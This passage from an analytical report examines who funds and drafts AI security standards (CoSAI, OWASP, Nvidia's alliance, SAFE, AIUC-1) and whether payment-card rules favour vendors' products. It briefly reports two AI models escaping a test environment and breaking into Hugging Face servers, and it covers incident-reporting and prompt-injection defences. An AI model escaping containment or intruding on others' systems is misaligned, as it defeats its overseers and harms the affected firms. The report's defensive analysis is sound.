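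The coalition's scope also suits AI developers. Its charter (CoSAI, 2024) covers attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or tricking it with hidden instructions. It leaves out models that write malware or phishing messages, which it treats as content safety. Yet one of the coalition's founding projects is a guide to the investments defenders need to make against AI models' hacking abilities. The coalition therefore advises potential victims on what to spend without limiting what its members' models may produce. This division of labour has an ordinary explanation, because content safety needs different experts and the charter lists other groups that work on AI risk, but it still places more of the duties on customers.

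Members can also contribute their own frameworks. The charter gives the example of Google, which may contribute work from its Secure AI Framework. Starting from an existing text saves time, but it also gives the company that wrote it an early advantage. CoSAI's open licences let anyone copy and change the result.

### Volunteers with sponsors

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of the ten most serious risks in web software. Its GenAI Security Project publishes a similar list for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Anyone can contribute, and volunteers do most of the work.

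In a November 2024 press release, OWASP (2024) announced a new edition of the list and a sponsorship programme. All eleven of the first sponsors sold security products or services. They included Palo Alto Networks, Lakera, Prompt Security and Lasso Security, whose chief executive had called for a universal AI security standard. Later sponsors were more varied. OWASP's *Sponsors and Supporters* page lists ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and OWASP (2026) quoted the technology company Fujitsu among its new sponsors.

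Sponsors pay between $7,500 and $35,000 a year, according to OWASP's *Sponsorship Comittment* page. In return, OWASP offers them joint webinars and puts their logos on every document the project produces, according to its *Become A Sponsor* page. On the same page, OWASP promises that "sponsorship does not impact project governance, which remains open and unbiased".

Even if that promise is true, a vendor can influence the project without sponsoring it. It can assign an engineer to write a chapter, and the project will welcome the help. Sponsorship money could not have influenced the 2024 list, because volunteers had finished it before the programme began. The logos are a more obvious problem. Someone who opens a guide to the dangers of AI sees the names of companies that sell protection against them, and may reasonably assume that OWASP recommends those companies.

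The sponsors' page also carries their advertising. Straiker, for example, claims "99% detection accuracy" there. The figure is not an OWASP test result, but it appears on the website of a body that readers trust to be neutral.

OWASP describes sponsors' role differently for a sister project, the OWASP AI Exchange, where it lists the chance to "participate in the development of global AI security guidelines, standards, and regulations" among the benefits. Since anyone can contribute to the Exchange, a sponsor may be paying for something that is already free. But the wording suggests to companies that money brings influence, which undermines OWASP's assurances elsewhere.

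The Exchange does better on disclosure, because its contributors' page lists employers next to names. OWASP credits 83 people from 25 countries. The project's leaders include Rob van der Veer of the consultancy Software Improvement Group, Behnaz Karimi of Accenture and Aruneesh Salhotra of Zenjin AI. Salhotra both co-leads the project and raises money for it as its contact for sponsors, though a small volunteer project may have nobody else to do this.

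### A body that sells training

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) publishes guidance on cloud computing and, more recently, AI. According to its *AI Safety Working Group* page, experts from industry, government, universities and civil society write the guidance together. The page quotes Matt Knight, head of security at OpenAI, predicting that the guidelines "will set standards that help ensure AI systems are built to be secure". The CSA has also set up the CSAI Foundation, a charity for its AI work.

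The CSA sells training and exams, including the Certificate of Cloud Security Knowledge, and runs a registry in which cloud companies declare that they follow its controls. Unlike a product maker, it has little reason to care whether a company buys an AI firewall from Lakera or Palo Alto Networks, but it can sell more courses if its guidance is long, changes often and becomes a requirement for jobs. Most readers would be better off with a short standard that an engineer could understand in an afternoon, but that would reduce the CSA's training income.

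### Nvidia's alliance and the companies that stayed out

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026. Members share free tools for protecting AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the alliance grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 in its first week. The newcomers included Visa, BlackRock and Capital One, which mostly buy security products rather than sell them.

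The launch came six days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, because safety filters made American commercial models less useful. At the time, the Trump administration was considering restricting such open models. Nvidia argued that defenders needed both open and closed models.

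The incident supports Nvidia's argument, but Nvidia has a commercial interest in that argument. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* page says open systems let defenders run advanced AI "on infrastructure they control". Companies that run their own models need chips, which Nvidia sells. Open models also make Nvidia less dependent on a few large AI developers, some of which design their own chips.

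Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did not join at the launch, and Muncaster reported that their reasons were unclear. They had still not joined a week later, according to SiliconANGLE, and The Stack reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were still not members.

All three earn money from closed models, so they may not want to publicly support a campaign for open ones. But Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to closed models, and both contributed tools to the alliance. The three companies also work with Nvidia on security elsewhere. All four were founding sponsors of CoSAI, and the Linux Foundation (2026) listed them as members of Akrites, which began a month before the alliance and aims to fix flaws in widely used open software.

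The leading developers' absence weakens the alliance because fewer of its people have inside knowledge of the most advanced models. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the vendor Exabeam, told Muncaster that these developers "need to be at the table" and that the industry needed rules on who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills, said many new AI security initiatives were attempts to set standards before governments could legislate.

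Members' contributions tend to come from their own lines of business. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, supplied tools for giving AI agents identities. Palo Alto Networks contributed two tools, Agent Guard and Agent Watch, and Microsoft supplied PyRIT, a toolkit for finding weaknesses in AI systems. Companies naturally share what they already know how to build. Free tools can also attract customers to a paid version, and they encourage people to see the problem as one the contributor solves.

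On 2 September Nvidia handed control of the alliance to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the foundation, a founding member of the alliance, promised neutral governance. The move should make it harder for Nvidia to change the rules alone. But the alliance's home page does not set out fees, voting rights or a conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much influence Nvidia has kept.

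### SAFE, a shared record of AI failures

In August the alliance published its first major proposal, a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential system for reporting incidents and near misses that involve AI. The system could help with the shortage of reliable evidence about threats. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters. Hugging Face had just been through an incident involving AI. None of the five is mainly a buyer of AI security products, although several large buyers already belonged to the alliance.

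If a company's AI agent got into another firm's computers by mistake, the draft would require the company to preserve the agent's instructions, logs, settings and login details, along with a timeline. The company would also tell the affected firm and report the incident to SAFE. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft gives members deadlines, such as 72 hours to notify customers. Reviewers would then examine the whole system, including whether a cloud provider or other supplier had undermined a safeguard the company relied on. If the same fault kept appearing, SAFE would publish a recommendation. For agents that stray into real systems, the draft suggests blocking internet access by default, listing permitted targets, and stopping the agent automatically when its permissions are uncertain.

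Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the disclosures as mandatory for participating companies. But no law requires companies to participate, and the Linux Foundation says the aim is shared learning, not blame or enforcement. Companies with the most embarrassing failures may therefore stay out.

The Linux Foundation compares SAFE with NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety. NASA does not sell airliners or run an airline, so a pilot who reports a mistake to it is not informing a competitor. Some of SAFE's likely members compete with one another and sell the defences it might recommend. A security vendor that helped to analyse the reports would learn which companies had just suffered a failure and could try to sell to them. The draft proposes independent governance in which no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings.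 To make that work, SAFE would need its own analysts and a rule against using reports to find customers.

It would also need to record how many agents are running, or its counts would have the same weakness as Visa's figure for thefts from small businesses. Suppose 9,000 agents lack a particular safeguard and produce 40 reports, while 1,000 agents have it and produce 10. The failure rates are then about 0.4% without the safeguard and 1% with it. These rates would not prove that the safeguard does harm, because companies may have used it on their riskiest agents. But a vendor could no longer present the 40 reports as proof that everyone needs it.

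The draft is open for public comment on GitHub. If the final version lets outside researchers study the reports with names removed, committees would have better evidence than the vendors' logs and surveys they now have to rely on.

### Smaller groups

On 11 August 2026 the AI Trust and Security Consortium announced that it would set standards for companies that use AI. Trust3 AI, a vendor, issued the press release, *AI Trust and Security Consortium (AITSC) Launches to Set Peer-Defined Standards* (2026), which describes the consortium as "independent" and "peer-governed". This does not show that Trust3 AI controls the consortium, because a company can start an independent group, as Nvidia may have done. To judge the consortium's independence, a buyer would need to know who pays for it, who can vote and whether the members could remove Trust3 AI from any role it holds.

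CREST, an international body for security firms, has written an AI Charter for its members. The charter sets rules for using AI in services such as penetration testing, in which a firm attacks a client's systems with permission to find their weaknesses. Signatories promise, among other things, to tell clients when they use AI, keep records of how they use it and have qualified people oversee it. *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 73 firms, about 10% of CREST's members, signed in July. CREST wrote the charter after reviewing existing frameworks and consulting its members and industry leaders, and its technical committee approved it.

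Vendors may ask for too much when they write rules for customers, because the customers pay, but security firms writing rules for themselves are more likely to ask for too little. The nine principles in CREST's charter are sensible, but most are general enough that a competent firm could sign without changing much. CREST openly favours self-regulation and hopes the charter will make "regulation less necessary and the compliance burden lighter".

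CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, told Poireault that it was "absolutely critical" to move on to detailed standards that someone could assess independently. Such standards would make the promises more meaningful, and could also bring in money for CREST, since it already accredits firms and examines individual testers.

### A standard from an insurance business

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that combines standards, audits and insurance, publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability and effects on society. A company that sells a customer-service agent, for example, can seek AIUC-1 certification to reassure its clients and then insure the agent against costly mistakes.

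A firewall maker earns money from each sale whether or not the firewall works, while an insurer pays for its customers' covered losses and so has a reason to find out which defences prevent them.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that use AI agents, and 2% of them make a claim each year for an average of $500,000. Claims cost the insurer $10 million a year, or $10,000 per customer. A safeguard that costs each customer $3,000 a year and halves the number of claims is worth requiring, because it reduces claims costs by $5,000 per customer. A second safeguard costs $8,000 a year and would reduce them by only another $1,000. Its maker would like the standard to require it, but an insurer with competitors has a reason to leave it out, because a rival could drop the requirement, charge $1,000 more for the policy and still save each customer $7,000.

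This depends on customers being able to switch to a cheaper standard, which an agent's maker could not do if large clients insisted on AIUC-1 by name. The insurer would then keep the $1,000 saving while its customers paid $8,000 for it. The card brands had a similar advantage over merchants.

Insurance also covers only part of the harm. If a policy pays up to $1 million and an agent causes losses of $20 million, the insurer bears 5%. People whose medical records leak may get nothing, and the insurer has no financial reason to protect them beyond what its policies cover. A standard based on insured losses could therefore give too little weight to rare disasters and to harms that are hard to price.

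Insurers also have reason to exaggerate threats, because frightened companies buy more cover. A long standard can help an insurer avoid paying claims. If a policy requires the customer to follow every clause, the insurer can probably find one that the customer broke after an incident, as investigators do after card-data breaches. Under a fair policy, the insurer would refuse a claim only if the broken clause contributed to the loss.

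Who bears the losses also matters. Some insurance businesses design and sell policies for a commission while another insurer pays the claims. A standard-setter in that position would lose some income or the insurer's trust if claims were high, but it would not pay the claims itself. It would have a stronger interest in preventing losses if its commission fell when claims rose.

Insurers could eventually provide a record of what happened to companies that followed their standard, which the other groups lack. If AIUC published claims for certified and uncertified agents of similar size and purpose, outsiders could see whether AIUC-1 was associated with fewer losses. Careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, so the comparison would need to allow for that. AIUC has a better incentive than a product vendor, but AI agents are too new to have produced many years of claims for it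 to learn from.

### The groups compared

| Group | Who pays | Who votes | Who drafts | Public comment | Must members disclose interests? | Income from certificates or training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Sponsors, $1,300 to $70,000 a year | Sponsors, plus one seat for outsiders | Anyone who signs the agreement | Yes, on GitHub | Not under its committee procedures | None in its charter |
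| OWASP GenAI Security Project | OWASP and sponsors, who pay $7,500 to $35,000 a year | Unclear | Volunteers | Anyone can contribute | Unclear | Unclear |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Unclear for its AI group | Unclear | Experts from several sectors | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Unclear | Unclear | Five named companies and others, for SAFE | Yes, on GitHub | Unclear | Unclear |
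| AI Trust and Security Consortium | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| CREST AI Charter | Unclear | Technical committee approved it | CREST, with members' help | Consulted members and industry leaders | Unclear | Yes, from accreditation and exams |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Unclear | AIUC | Unclear | Unclear | Linked to certification and insurance |

The table covers how to comment on a draft better than it covers who makes the final decision. The exception is CoSAI, whose voting rules put sponsors in charge. No group in the table clearly requires the people who write its standards to disclose what they or their employers would gain. The groups could easily fix this by listing in each document its authors, their employers and any product they sell that would help a reader comply.

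The groups also share members. Palo Alto Networks was one of OWASP's first sponsors, is a premier sponsor of CoSAI and contributed tools to Nvidia's alliance. It also sits on the payment-card council's advisory board. Cisco co-chairs CoSAI's board and helped to draft SAFE. Large vendors can afford to join many groups, and their engineers may give each one good advice. But if three groups recommend the same defence, a buyer should check whether the same few companies suggested it to all three.

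### MOSAIC and the problem of too much advice

So many groups give advice that defenders complain they cannot tell whose to follow. On 21 April 2026, representatives of seven organisations met in Arlington, Virginia, and formed Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination (MOSAIC). SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) lists the organisations as OWASP, CoSAI, the CSA, the SANS Institute, the Center for Internet Security, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning and NIST, the American government's standards agency.

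Rob Lee, SANS's chief AI officer, said conflicting guidance had been slowing defenders down for two years. SANS trains security staff, and Lee said its students got different answers from sources they respected when they asked which framework to follow. The announcement gives the example of someone opening ten documents and finding ten definitions of "AI risk". The term might mean an attacker stealing a model in one document and a chatbot giving bad medical advice in another. A security team following the first could believe it has dealt with AI risk, while managers who have read the second expect it to check the chatbot's answers.

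MOSAIC's first tasks are to agree on what "safety", "security" and "risk" mean, share information about planned work, and decide how other organisations can join. It does not plan to write another framework. The OWASP AI Exchange has supplied a catalogue that links matching terms and controls in different standards. A company that follows one standard could use the catalogue to see how much of another it has covered, instead of paying a consultant to compare them.

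The announcement says that fragmentation causes "real incidents", but its figures do not show this. They come from a SANS survey in which 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the skills to deal with current threats, and 27% reported breaches linked to such gaps. A team can lack skills even when all the guidance agrees. SANS also sells training, so it benefits when a survey finds skills gaps. To test the claim, researchers could give similar teams either one framework or several conflicting ones and compare how well they secured the same system.

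MOSAIC's members have some reason to keep their frameworks separate. The CSA and SANS sell courses, and CoSAI has to persuade sponsors to pay for its work. If one short standard replaced all the others, most of these organisations would lose some of their purpose, so linking the frameworks is easier for them to accept than retiring any. Linking them will help readers who have to use several, but it won't reduce the number they are expected to know.

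## Do vendor-written requirements describe vendors' products?

A company can use MOSAIC's catalogue to see which controls appear in several frameworks. But it has to read the clauses to find out whether a shared control requires a security result or a product that one of the frameworks' authors sells.

### A test for product-shaped requirements

Three questions help to identify a product-shaped requirement:

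1. Does the clause state a result or name a tool?
2. Can a company comply by a cheaper method?
3. Did firms that sell the tool take part in drafting the clause?

A clause that names a tool may do buyers little harm if they can also satisfy it with free software or a change of habits. But if the clause rules out cheaper methods and came from a committee that included the tool's sellers, it needs a good technical reason.

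One rule in the payment-card standard clearly requires a result rather than a product. The current version of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (version 4.0.1, 2024) forbids merchants from keeping a card's security code, PIN or full magnetic-stripe data once the bank has authorised the payment. The cheapest way to comply is to delete the data. Companies that sell encryption gain nothing from the rule, because it applies even to encrypted data.

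### Why name a tool at all?

It is easier to check that a company has a security tool than that the tool achieves its goal. An assessor can confirm that a company has anti-malware software by comparing a list of its computers with a list of installations, but it is much harder to confirm the standard's stated goal for that software, that "Malware cannot execute or infect other system components".

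Small firms also need instructions they can follow. A florist who has to "prevent malicious code from running" may not know where to start, but can install a program and switch on automatic updates. Indiana University's cybersecurity research centre (CACR) had a similar problem when it built a security assessment for the state's local governments. It wanted a "doable, meaningful standard", according to CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, but found no existing one it could reasonably adopt whole.

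AI frameworks can also be vaguely worded. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists 136 security concerns in three frameworks, from NIST, Britain's data protection regulator and the European Commission, and attributes many of them to missing instructions. Five researchers read the frameworks line by line, and four industry experts checked the findings. Public bodies can therefore write unclear rules without vendors' involvement. The 136 concerns are experts' judgments about what could go wrong, not a count of incidents, and the British and European texts were not meant to be strict security standards.

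Firms benefit when a clause names a product they make, but loose wording also benefits some people, such as the assessors who wanted a camera at every till. A clause that states only a result creates work for the consultants and assessors who decide whether a company has achieved it.

### Anti-malware software

Requirement 5.2.1 of the card standard names a tool: "An anti-malware solution(s) is deployed on all system components", except those that the company has evaluated and found not to be at risk. The company can use free software, though, if it detects all known types of malware, updates itself and meets the other conditions.

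The standard also lets the software use either regular and real-time scans or continuous analysis of how programs behave. Both the older antivirus makers and the newer rivals they once quarrelled with over AMTSO can therefore sell to merchants.

To use the exemption, a company must list the computers that it considers safe without the software and review the list periodically. The accompanying non-binding guidance suggests supporting each decision with "industry evidence, vendor resources, and best practices". A company that follows this guidance would get some of its evidence for going without the software from the firms that sell it.

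The standard does not list who wrote each clause, so outsiders cannot tell whether antivirus makers helped to write this one. The case for the clause is still strong, because most merchants could not build an equivalent defence themselves.

### Web application firewalls

The rules for public websites have dropped a cheaper method. Until 31 March 2025, Requirement 6.4.1 let a merchant choose between a tool that blocks attacks, such as a web application firewall, and a specialist review. A merchant that chose the review had to have it done at least once a year and after every significant change, and correct every flaw it found.

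Requirement 6.4.2 then removed the choice by requiring that "an automated technical solution is deployed that continually detects and prevents web-based attacks". The guidance gives a web application firewall as its example. The compliance firm SecurityMetrics is blunter in *What's Changed with 4.0.1*: "You have to do a web application firewall of some kind."

The stated objective also changed. The older objective was to have websites "protected against malicious attacks", and the new one adds "in real time". A merchant that finds and repairs its website's flaws could argue that it met the old objective, but would struggle to show that it meets the new one without a tool that monitors traffic, so even the objective, which should describe a result, now presupposes a type of tool.

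There are good arguments for the change. Attackers may discover a flaw the month after a review, and a firewall can block some attacks while the merchant fixes it. The standard still requires merchants to write secure software and install critical updates within a month, so the firewall is an extra layer of protection. For some merchants, a firewall was probably always cheaper than hiring a specialist. The change hurts merchants that already review their code well, because they now have to pay for a firewall too.

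The new clause benefited any assessor that also sells firewalls. That is a reason to seek its drafting history, but it doesn't show who wrote the clause.

Under what is called the customised approach, a large company can meet the objective of most of these clauses by its own method if it documents the method, analyses the risk, tests the result and gives the evidence to its assessor. The assessor then devises further tests, and is not allowed to assess a control it helped design. A bank could, for example, let its tills run only a short list of approved programs and argue that this keeps malware out as well as a scanner would.

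Merchants that assess themselves by questionnaire cannot use this approach unless they bring in a qualified assessor. The council reserves it for companies with well-developed risk management, which is reasonable, since without an assessor nobody would check the controls a small merchant designed for itself. But the restriction makes a cheaper method hardest to use for the businesses that would benefit most from one.

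### How card thieves led to the script rules

An online shop's payment page usually runs small programs, called scripts, in the customer's browser. Some belong to the shop and others to advertisers or companies that count visitors. Any script may be able to read a card number as the customer types it, so a thief who alters one can steal from everyone who pays.

The PCI Security Standards Council dates these attacks, often called Magecart, to 2015. In some, the purchase goes through normally and nobody notices the theft. In others, the customer fills in a false form, sees an error message and enters the details again in the real form. The shop's servers may show nothing unusual, because the theft happens in the browser.

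In response, version 4.0 of the card standard added two rules in 2022, which became binding after 31 March 2025. Under Requirement 6.4.3, a shop must authorise each script on its payment page, make sure nobody has tampered with it and keep a list explaining why each script is necessary. The requirement specifies only "a method" for the first two tasks, so it comes close to stating a result.

Requirement 11.6.1 comes closer to describing a product. It calls for a "change- and tamper-detection mechanism" that examines the page as the browser receives it, weekly or at an interval the shop has justified. The accompanying guidance notes that such mechanisms are often "subscription or cloud-based", although a company may build its own.

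The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Page Security and Preventing E-Skimming* (2025) describes several ways to comply with two rules, which it divides into eight elements, such as keeping a list of scripts and raising alerts. Webpage monitoring and proxy services, which vendors usually sell, can help with all eight. Two other methods are free browser features. Content Security Policy, which limits where a page's scripts can come from, can help with six elements, and Sub-resource Integrity, which blocks a script whose contents have changed, can help with two. The guidance also accepts other methods for every element.

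Suppose a shop has six scripts on its payment page. It deletes two that serve advertisements and uses Subresource Integrity to lock the other four, which rarely change. It keeps the list in a spreadsheet. A short program loads the page every week, compares the scripts and page settings with the last approved version, and emails the owner about any difference. A competent programmer could set this up without a subscription. A retailer with sixty scripts that change daily would probably need to buy monitoring. Neither rule applies to a shop that sends customers to its payment provider's own page.

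The script rules therefore do better than the firewall rule on cost, even though vendors had opportunities to influence them.

### The vendors who advised on the script rules

Jscrambler, which sells protection for website scripts, announced in March 2021 that it had joined the card council (Jscrambler, 2021). This was a year before version 4.0 appeared, so much of the drafting may already have been done. In the PCI Security Standards Council's *Spotlight on Jscrambler, a New Principal Participating Organization*, the company says it later moved to a more senior membership because it thought it "could have a bigger impact". Crowdfund Insider's *JScrambler, PCI Security Standards Council to Help Secure Payment Data Globally* (2023) carried a statement that the company would have "a significant impact" on the direction of the council's standards.

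Jscrambler's technology chief, Pedro Fortuna, and its security adviser, John Elliott, have sat on the council's Board of Advisors since 2023, according to Jscrambler (2025). Elliott (2023) says in *The Challenge of Managing e-Commerce JavaScript* that he belonged to the working group that developed version 4.0. He has also worked as an assessor, for a merchant and for a card brand. Elliott helped to develop the standard and now advises a company that benefits from it, but this does not show that he worked for Jscrambler at the time.

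The advisory seat also has marketing value. Jscrambler promotes a compliance tool as "The only solution developed by" a company with both its membership rank and a seat on the advisory board. The tool is free, which helps small shops and may bring Jscrambler paying customers.

In early 2025 the council set up a task force to explain the two script rules. *New Information Supplement* (Malone, 2025) lists its members as council staff, card brands, assessors, a small-business group and members of the Board of Advisors, but names no companies. The firm usd, which assesses merchants, says that one of its consultants took part. Jscrambler or another vendor may have contributed through the board, but the council's announcement does not show whether any did.

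Only the task force could review the draft, and it had one week in February to comment, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Draft Guidance for Requirements 6.4.3 and 11.6.1 for Stakeholder Feedback* (2025). The finished guidance is still at least as critical of vendors' products as of the free methods. It warns that monitoring software can slow a page down or interfere with other scripts, and that proxy services may raise false alarms. If vendors helped write it, other members seem to have limited their influence.

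### The 2025 change for small merchants

In January 2025, two months before the two script rules became binding, the council removed both from Self-Assessment Questionnaire A, a short form for merchants that outsource all their card handling. Many of the smallest online shops use this form. They must now confirm instead that their site is "not susceptible to attacks from scripts" that could affect their online sales system (PCI Security Standards Council, 2025).

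The PCI Security Standards Council described its updates that month as a response to stakeholders' feedback. Sellers of script monitoring lost a large group of potential customers who would otherwise have had to comply. One of these sellers, Akamai, argued in *PCI DSS v4.0.1* that the new flexibility "does not mean reduced security risk". That is true, since a shop's risk of theft does not depend on which questionnaire it fills in, but a seller would be expected to say so anyway. If vendors controlled the standard, the council would probably not have exempted so many of their potential customers.

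The replacement also shows the weakness of stating only a result. A florist with a payment form on her website has no obvious way to know whether the site is "not susceptible", and the council had to publish an explanation of how merchants could meet the condition. A cautious merchant might buy monitoring just to be able to confirm honestly that its site meets it.

From May 2025, larger merchants could also avoid the script rules if they and their assessors agreed to use the questionnaire's conditions to mark those rules as not applicable. In August 2026 the council began requiring merchants to consult their bank or the card networks first, according to *PCI Council Revises FAQ 1331* (2026) by the monitoring vendor Reflectiz. The revision helps companies that sell monitoring, but it also stops an assessor from waiving a rule for the client that pays it, and that is enough to justify it.

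### The same test for AI controls

A committee could turn the card standard's firewall rule into an AI firewall rule by replacing "public-facing web applications" with "AI applications" and "web-based attacks" with "prompt injection". A company that had already removed its assistant's ability to send email would still have to install a filter. The older Requirement 6.4.1 would be a better model because it let companies either repair the weakness or filter the attacks.

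The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is a catalogue of controls in 18 areas, beginning with auditing. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) explains these controls to companies that build AI applications. Under control A&A-06, companies should maintain "a risk-based corrective action plan" for problems that an audit finds. This control passes the test easily, because a company can write and follow such a plan without special software. The guidelines also recommend comparing security tests before and after a repair, and tracking false positives and negatives. A company that did this would soon notice if its AI firewall blocked too many harmless messages.

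Control A&A-02, "Conduct independent audit and assurance assessments according to relevant standards at least annually," is a mixed case. It names no software, but it creates yearly demand for auditors. The guidance requires them to be independent of the teams that build and run the system. That might allow a large company to use its own audit department, but a ten-person start-up would almost certainly have to hire someone. The guidance also lists the Cloud Security Alliance's own AI security framework among the relevant standards, ahead of two from ISO. Companies can use the others, but the Alliance has some interest in recommending its own framework because it sells training.

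The control that comes closest to an AI firewall is A&A-03, on planning audits according to risk. Under its guidance, application builders should concentrate on "input/output validation controls", among other things. An AI firewall validates inputs and outputs, but so can a few lines of the application's own code. If a shop's AI assistant only needs to report the status of an order, a programmer can restrict its replies to "packed", "sent" and "delivered", so that an injected instruction cannot make it reveal a customer's address. Builders can therefore follow the guidance without buying a firewall, but an auditor who cannot read code may find a purchased one easier to approve.

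Audits depend more on people than on products, so audit controls are less likely to name a tool than controls for protecting models or applications. The latter are the best place in the matrix to look for requirements that describe products.

Under the guidance for another control, A&A-01, companies should draw on OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language models. A list of risks does not require anyone to buy anything, but each remedy listed with a risk needs to be checked separately for whether it calls for a product. Limiting what an assistant can do would not, while putting a filter in front of it would, though that advice is reasonable if a company can choose another method.

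### Do required controls work?

Even a fairly worded requirement wastes money if the control it requires does not reduce harm. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities, that compared real organisations' defences with what later happened to those organisations.

The most effective measure was to reduce the attack surface, meaning the number of ways into a system, for example by closing unused connections. Installing security updates promptly came second. An ordinary IT team can do both with free public advice. The review found the least support for steering organisations towards particular security products. The main findings rest on data from companies with different interests:

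| Finding | Source of the data | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|
| A second login check cut break-ins to accounts by 99% | Microsoft | Was testing its own service |
| A device-based login check stopped 94% of phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones | Google | Was testing its own service |
| Companies that hardened their systems were 5.58 times less likely to make an insurance claim | Marsh, an insurance broker | Sells insurance, not login checks or updates |
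| Companies with one unrepaired critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim | Coalition, an insurer | Pays for losses, and employs both reviewers |
| Users of one brand of remote-access software were 2.6 times more likely to suffer ransomware | BitSight, a security ratings firm | Sells ratings |
| More open connections went with more signs of break-ins at large companies | University researchers | None obvious |
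| Six basic measures went with a fall in the share of firms attacked, from 80% to 42% | University researchers' survey | None obvious, but firms reported on themselves |

Estimates of how well the second login check works can vary greatly by source. Microsoft's figure is 99%. In Marsh's data, the check had the weakest effect of eleven controls, and companies that used it were about 31% less likely to make a claim (a factor of 1.44). Both figures may be right, because Microsoft counted accounts and Marsh counted companies. If a company protects 950 of its 1,000 accounts, attackers can try the other 50. Marsh also relied on questionnaires, and companies that want insurance have a reason to overstate their defences.

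Woods and Seymour conclude that how well an organisation uses a control matters more than whether it has the control, and that rules requiring specific controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk much. This weakens the best argument for requiring particular types of product, which is that compliance is easy to check. An assessor can quickly confirm that a firewall exists, but its benefit depends on whether someone has set it up properly and reads its alerts.

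A security product can be associated with more harm. Coalition found that customers with exposed Fortinet devices, which provide remote access, were three times as likely to make a claim. A standard that required remote-access software regardless of its quality could make some companies less safe.

These studies mostly show correlations. Banks, for example, suffer many attacks despite spending heavily on defence, because criminals target them. Researchers also study what they can see from outside a network, which favours open connections and missing updates over internal controls. Woods and Seymour both have ties to Coalition, whose data they include. Still, they are reassured that so much commercial research favours measures that are hard to sell. They compare this to health companies recommending fresh air and exercise.

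The clause of the card standard with the best evidence is the one-month deadline for critical updates, which names no product. Even that rule may waste effort, since attackers exploit only about 5% of known flaws, though a company may not know which ones. Marsh's data gives some support to monitoring individual computers, which modern anti-malware products do. But the review does not single out any result on web application firewalls, payment-page scripts or AI firewalls. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* identifies the wider problem that governments lack the measurements to rank security practices by how well they work.

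### What drafting records could prove

Wording that suits a vendor is weak evidence of influence, because committees can choose the same wording for sound technical reasons. Suppose 80% of committees under a vendor's influence would require a firewall, and 60% of other committees would require one on technical grounds. A reader who starts out thinking influence is 50% likely should raise that estimate only to 57% after seeing the requirement (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6)).

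Drafting records could change the estimate much more. For the firewall rule, the useful records would be the dated drafts, the name and employer of whoever proposed dropping the review option, the objections, and the reasons for rejecting them. If a firewall maker supplied the wording and the committee rejected the cheaper option without explanation, influence would be the more likely explanation. If the card brands proposed the wording after finding that merchants with yearly reviews suffered more thefts than merchants with firewalls, the clause would look like sound advice, even if firewall makers also supported it.

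Outsiders cannot currently make this check. The PCI Security Standards Council invited comments on the current standard between 3 June and 20 July 2026, as a first step towards the next version (*Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions*, 2026). Only eligible stakeholders could take part, and they had to accept a non-disclosure agreement before downloading the document (*Request for Comments*). The council asked for ideas that would support "future technology and AI innovation", so vendors of AI defences had a chance to propose clauses that the public could not see.

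Some secrecy is defensible, because a draft may reveal weaknesses that merchants have not yet fixed. The council could meet that concern by publishing the comments, with the names of the commenters' employers, a year after each new version takes effect. CoSAI already publishes its drafts and comments on GitHub. Neither record would include private conversations between vendors and committee members, but a committee would find it harder to defend a bad reason for rejecting a cheaper method if it had to publish that reason.

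## Have vendors captured the public bodies that set AI security rules?

Secret drafting records are a bigger problem when the standard has legal force. The payment-card council answers to the card brands, but the European Union and the American government are supposed to act for everyone. Both rely on companies to help define what safe and secure AI means. Critics often say that companies have captured these public bodies, meaning that the companies have turned them away from the public interest, not merely influenced them.

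### What someone has to prove

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. In his account, established companies welcome strict regulation, such as licensing, because it keeps new competitors out. Later scholars also count cases in which companies get rules weakened as capture, as Wei, Ezell and colleagues explain in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024).

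Both versions matter for AI security. A firm that makes AI firewalls gains from a strict rule that requires them, while an AI developer gains from a weak rule on developers. Google and Microsoft are in both businesses, so they could benefit from either.

Some definitions of capture are too loose to be useful. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition, which covers any process by which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". By that definition, a hospital association that persuades a ministry to correct a mistake in a draft has captured the ministry.

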